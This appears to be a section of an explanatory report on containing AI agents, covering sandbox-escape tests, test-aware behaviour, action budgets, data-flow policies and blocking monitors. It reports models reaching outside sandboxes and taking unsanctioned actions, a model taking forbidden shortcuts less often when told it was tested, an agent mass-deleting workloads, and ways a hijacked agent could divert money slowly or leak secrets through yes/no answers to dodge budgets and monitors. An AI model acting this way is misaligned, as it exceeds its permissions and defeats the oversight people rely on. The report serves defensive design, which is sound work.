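In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off.

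Newer models use material from outside their sandbox much less often in tests designed to tempt them. In November, Anthropic published results from more than 1,800 scenarios with deliberately weakened sandboxes. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

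A second test, Siren, measures how often models reach outside a sandbox and, separately, how often they misuse what they find there. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. The models had no explicit permission to leave and ran without their usual product safeguards. According to Faisal, the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but in just 0.6% to 1.6% they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%.

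None of these figures estimates how often agents overreach in ordinary work, because the researchers built the scenarios to provoke it. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the environment was a benchmark of agent behavior. This suggests that low rates in tests may understate how often models misbehave in real use. By contrast, O'Rahilly told WIRED, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), that other experiments show Claude acting more responsibly when it takes a scenario to be real. The two findings may concern different models and kinds of behavior, so neither is a reliable basis for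 adjusting the November rates.

The sandbox tests are also only indirect evidence about harm within permissions, since they measure whether a model crosses a boundary. A service can often block such a crossing, but an equally reckless action inside the boundary, such as deleting a mailbox folder to make a task easier, would pass every check on the credential.

Clear instructions reduce overreach. Faisal reports that naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. One rule was to stop and report when a task needed something the model lacked. Removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by at most six percentage points, so pressure mattered less than instructions about what was allowed. A tool for reporting problems lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points, probably because it gave the agent an alternative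 to giving up. With the rules, the reporting tool and Anthropic's automated approver together, models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. These measures still depend partly on the model's cooperation, whereas the protections below are meant to work without it.

### Limits on the number and value of actions

One way to contain the harm an agent can do within its permissions is to limit the amount. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, a talk by an Anthropic engineer (Malhotra, 2026), describes an agent that was cleaning up unused workloads (jobs running on shared machines). An error removed the filter from its deletion command, so the command matched every workload. It deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. The agent was using Malhotra's own token, and he was permitted to do everything it did.

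Malhotra proposes a budget that refills, such as a fixed number of deletions per hour. The agent needs no approval while it stays within the budget, and a program between the agent and the service, called a proxy, rejects anything beyond it. At the rate of deletion in this incident, a limit of 20 deletions an hour would have stopped the agent after nine seconds and saved 180 workloads.

The agent also needs a limit on its total deletions, because separate limits can together allow too many. After the incident, a neighboring team limited deletions per hour for each kind of resource and each namespace (a separate area of the shared system). The 200 deleted workloads came to about ten per engineer. If every engineer had a separate namespace, a limit of 20 for each would have allowed all the deletions.

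For payments, a budget needs to limit value as well as number. Suppose an agent may pay supplier invoices of up to $500 each and $3,000 a day in total. If *B* is the daily budget and *d* is the number of days until somebody notices the misuse, the loss is at most:

*B* × *d*

| | Noticed after 1 day | Noticed after 30 days | Noticed after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent diverts the full $3,000 a day | $3,000 | $90,000 | $1,095,000 |
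| Agent diverts $100 a day | $100 | $3,000 | $36,500 |

The budget works well against a hijacked agent that tries to empty the account on the first day, but much less well against one that diverts $100 a day, because its spending never comes near the limit. Lowering the limit enough to stop the second agent would block legitimate payments long before it blocked the diversion.

A second budget that does not refill would force a review. Suppose the agent normally pays $1,500 a day in genuine invoices, and a person must check the payments after every $20,000. With another $100 diverted each day, spending reaches that total after 12.5 days, by which time $1,250 has been lost. The reviewer still has to find the false payments among the real ones, but the agent can't postpone the review by diverting money slowly, because genuine payments use up the budget too.

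Budgets work poorly against leaks. One email can carry a month of correspondence, so limiting the number of messages hardly helps. Limiting message length slows the copying of a whole mailbox, but a password or reset link fits in almost any message.

An agent must also not be able to reset its own count. Malhotra points out that if agents state their own identity, one that has used up its allowance can return under a new name and get another. In his design, the proxy attaches an identity that the agent cannot change, and any jobs the agent starts inherit it. People can override the deletion limit in exceptional cases, but not inside an agent's session.

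### Rules on where data may flow

A more useful rule for the mailbox would limit where its contents can go. Two research systems, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, track data as an agent uses it and check the data's origin and confidentiality before the agent acts.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any email. The second reads the emails and extracts values from them, but it has no tools, so an injected instruction cannot make it send anything. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

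FIDES lets an agent plan as it goes and labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness. If untrusted text has influenced the agent's plan, FIDES can refuse a consequential action. It can also hide untrusted text from the planning model and have an isolated model answer narrow questions about it, so reading one suspicious email does not block the rest of the task.

A simple policy for the mailbox would be that a reply may go only to someone entitled to read everything that went into it:

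readers(reply) = readers(message 1) ∩ readers(message 2) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means the people who appear in every set. Suppose the user has a confidential message from Ann, a colleague, and another from Ben, an outsider, with an injected instruction to quote Ann's. The user and Ann may read Ann's message, and the user and Ben may read Ben's. Only the user may read a reply that draws on both, so the software refuses to send it to Ben. It allows a reply to Ben that draws only on his own message.

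This rule does not depend on why the agent tried to send the reply, so it applies to both hijacked and misaligned agents. The trust labels in FIDES are less general because they prevent outside text from steering the agent, and a misaligned agent can do harm without it. In CaMeL, a misaligned first model could write a harmful program from the start, and only the policy could block it.

Real work often requires exceptions. If the user wants the agent to send Ann's invoice to an accountant who is not among its original readers, the user has to approve the transfer. With too many exceptions, careless approval becomes a problem again. The labels must also be correct, as Xu and colleagues' tests of per-call authorization showed.

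An agent can also leak information through its choices. Suppose Ben asks a hijacked agent 20 harmless-looking yes-or-no questions, and the agent uses each answer to reveal one binary digit of a secret six-digit code. Twenty answers are enough because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, the number of possible six-digit codes. None of the replies contains text from the confidential message. A stricter system would prevent this leak by treating everything the model writes after seeing the code as confidential, but it would also block many innocent replies.

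The agent can do harm without sending data to anyone who isn't entitled to it. For example, it can insult Ann, delete her message or accept a bad offer on the user's behalf.

### Effects that can be undone

Malhotra suggests deciding what an agent may do alone by asking whether it can restore the previous state by itself and how bad the result would be if it were wrong. If the agent can undo the action and the possible damage is acceptable, the system records the action and lets it proceed. Otherwise, somebody else must approve it. In his example, an agent may switch a new software feature on and off for staff and test traffic, but releasing the feature to customers requires a separate key that the agent does not hold.

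Deleted messages can stay in a recoverable folder, much as Railway now delays the deletion of stored data. Sent messages are harder to reverse, because nothing can undo the leak once the attacker has read them. A ten-minute hold would let the user cancel the reply containing the month of correspondence, but only if the user checked the outgoing mail in that time.

Recovery periods help only if somebody notices the damage in time, which is unlikely with an agent that leaks or diverts a little each day. Malhotra also considers whether a mistake will be visible. His team's agent may switch a disabled software test back on, because a wrong decision makes the build fail visibly. Only a person may disable a test, since a mistake there can leave every check passing while a fault reaches customers. This distinction works well for honest mistakes, but an agent that wanted to do harm could look for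 damage that nobody would notice among the actions it may take alone, so those actions need some checking too.

### Monitoring that stops the agent

Monitoring can detect a pattern that no single call reveals. Malhotra describes an agent that investigated failed software tests. One morning it opened far more investigations than usual, which triggered an alert to the engineer on duty. Each investigation was reasonable by itself, but dozens concerned the same underlying fault. Malhotra compares such alerts to a smoke detector because they report a problem without preventing it.

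Other monitors can intervene. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes that followed the July incidents and the UK test. According to Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape*, the changes include a system that monitors test runs in real time and can block an action, end the run and alert a person.

Anthropic later tested several monitors on the three incidents it had first disclosed. The new blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably, and the automated approver in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that examined the models' written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistakes. The blocking monitors' results are encouraging, but Anthropic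 introduced these monitors after the incidents, and they may do less well on new cases.

Spreading harm over many calls gives a monitor more chances to catch it. If the monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each leaking email, and the agent sends ten a day, the chance of at least one alert within five days is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. As with repeated checks at renewal, this holds only if the chances are independent. Somebody also has to act on the alert. If a company's agents send 40,000 emails a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it will raise 400 false alarms daily, and a real alert could easily go unread.

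Stopping the agent means ending its session, canceling any jobs it has started and refusing to renew its tokens. If the service cannot revoke tokens already in use, a short lifetime limits how long any copies of them keep working.
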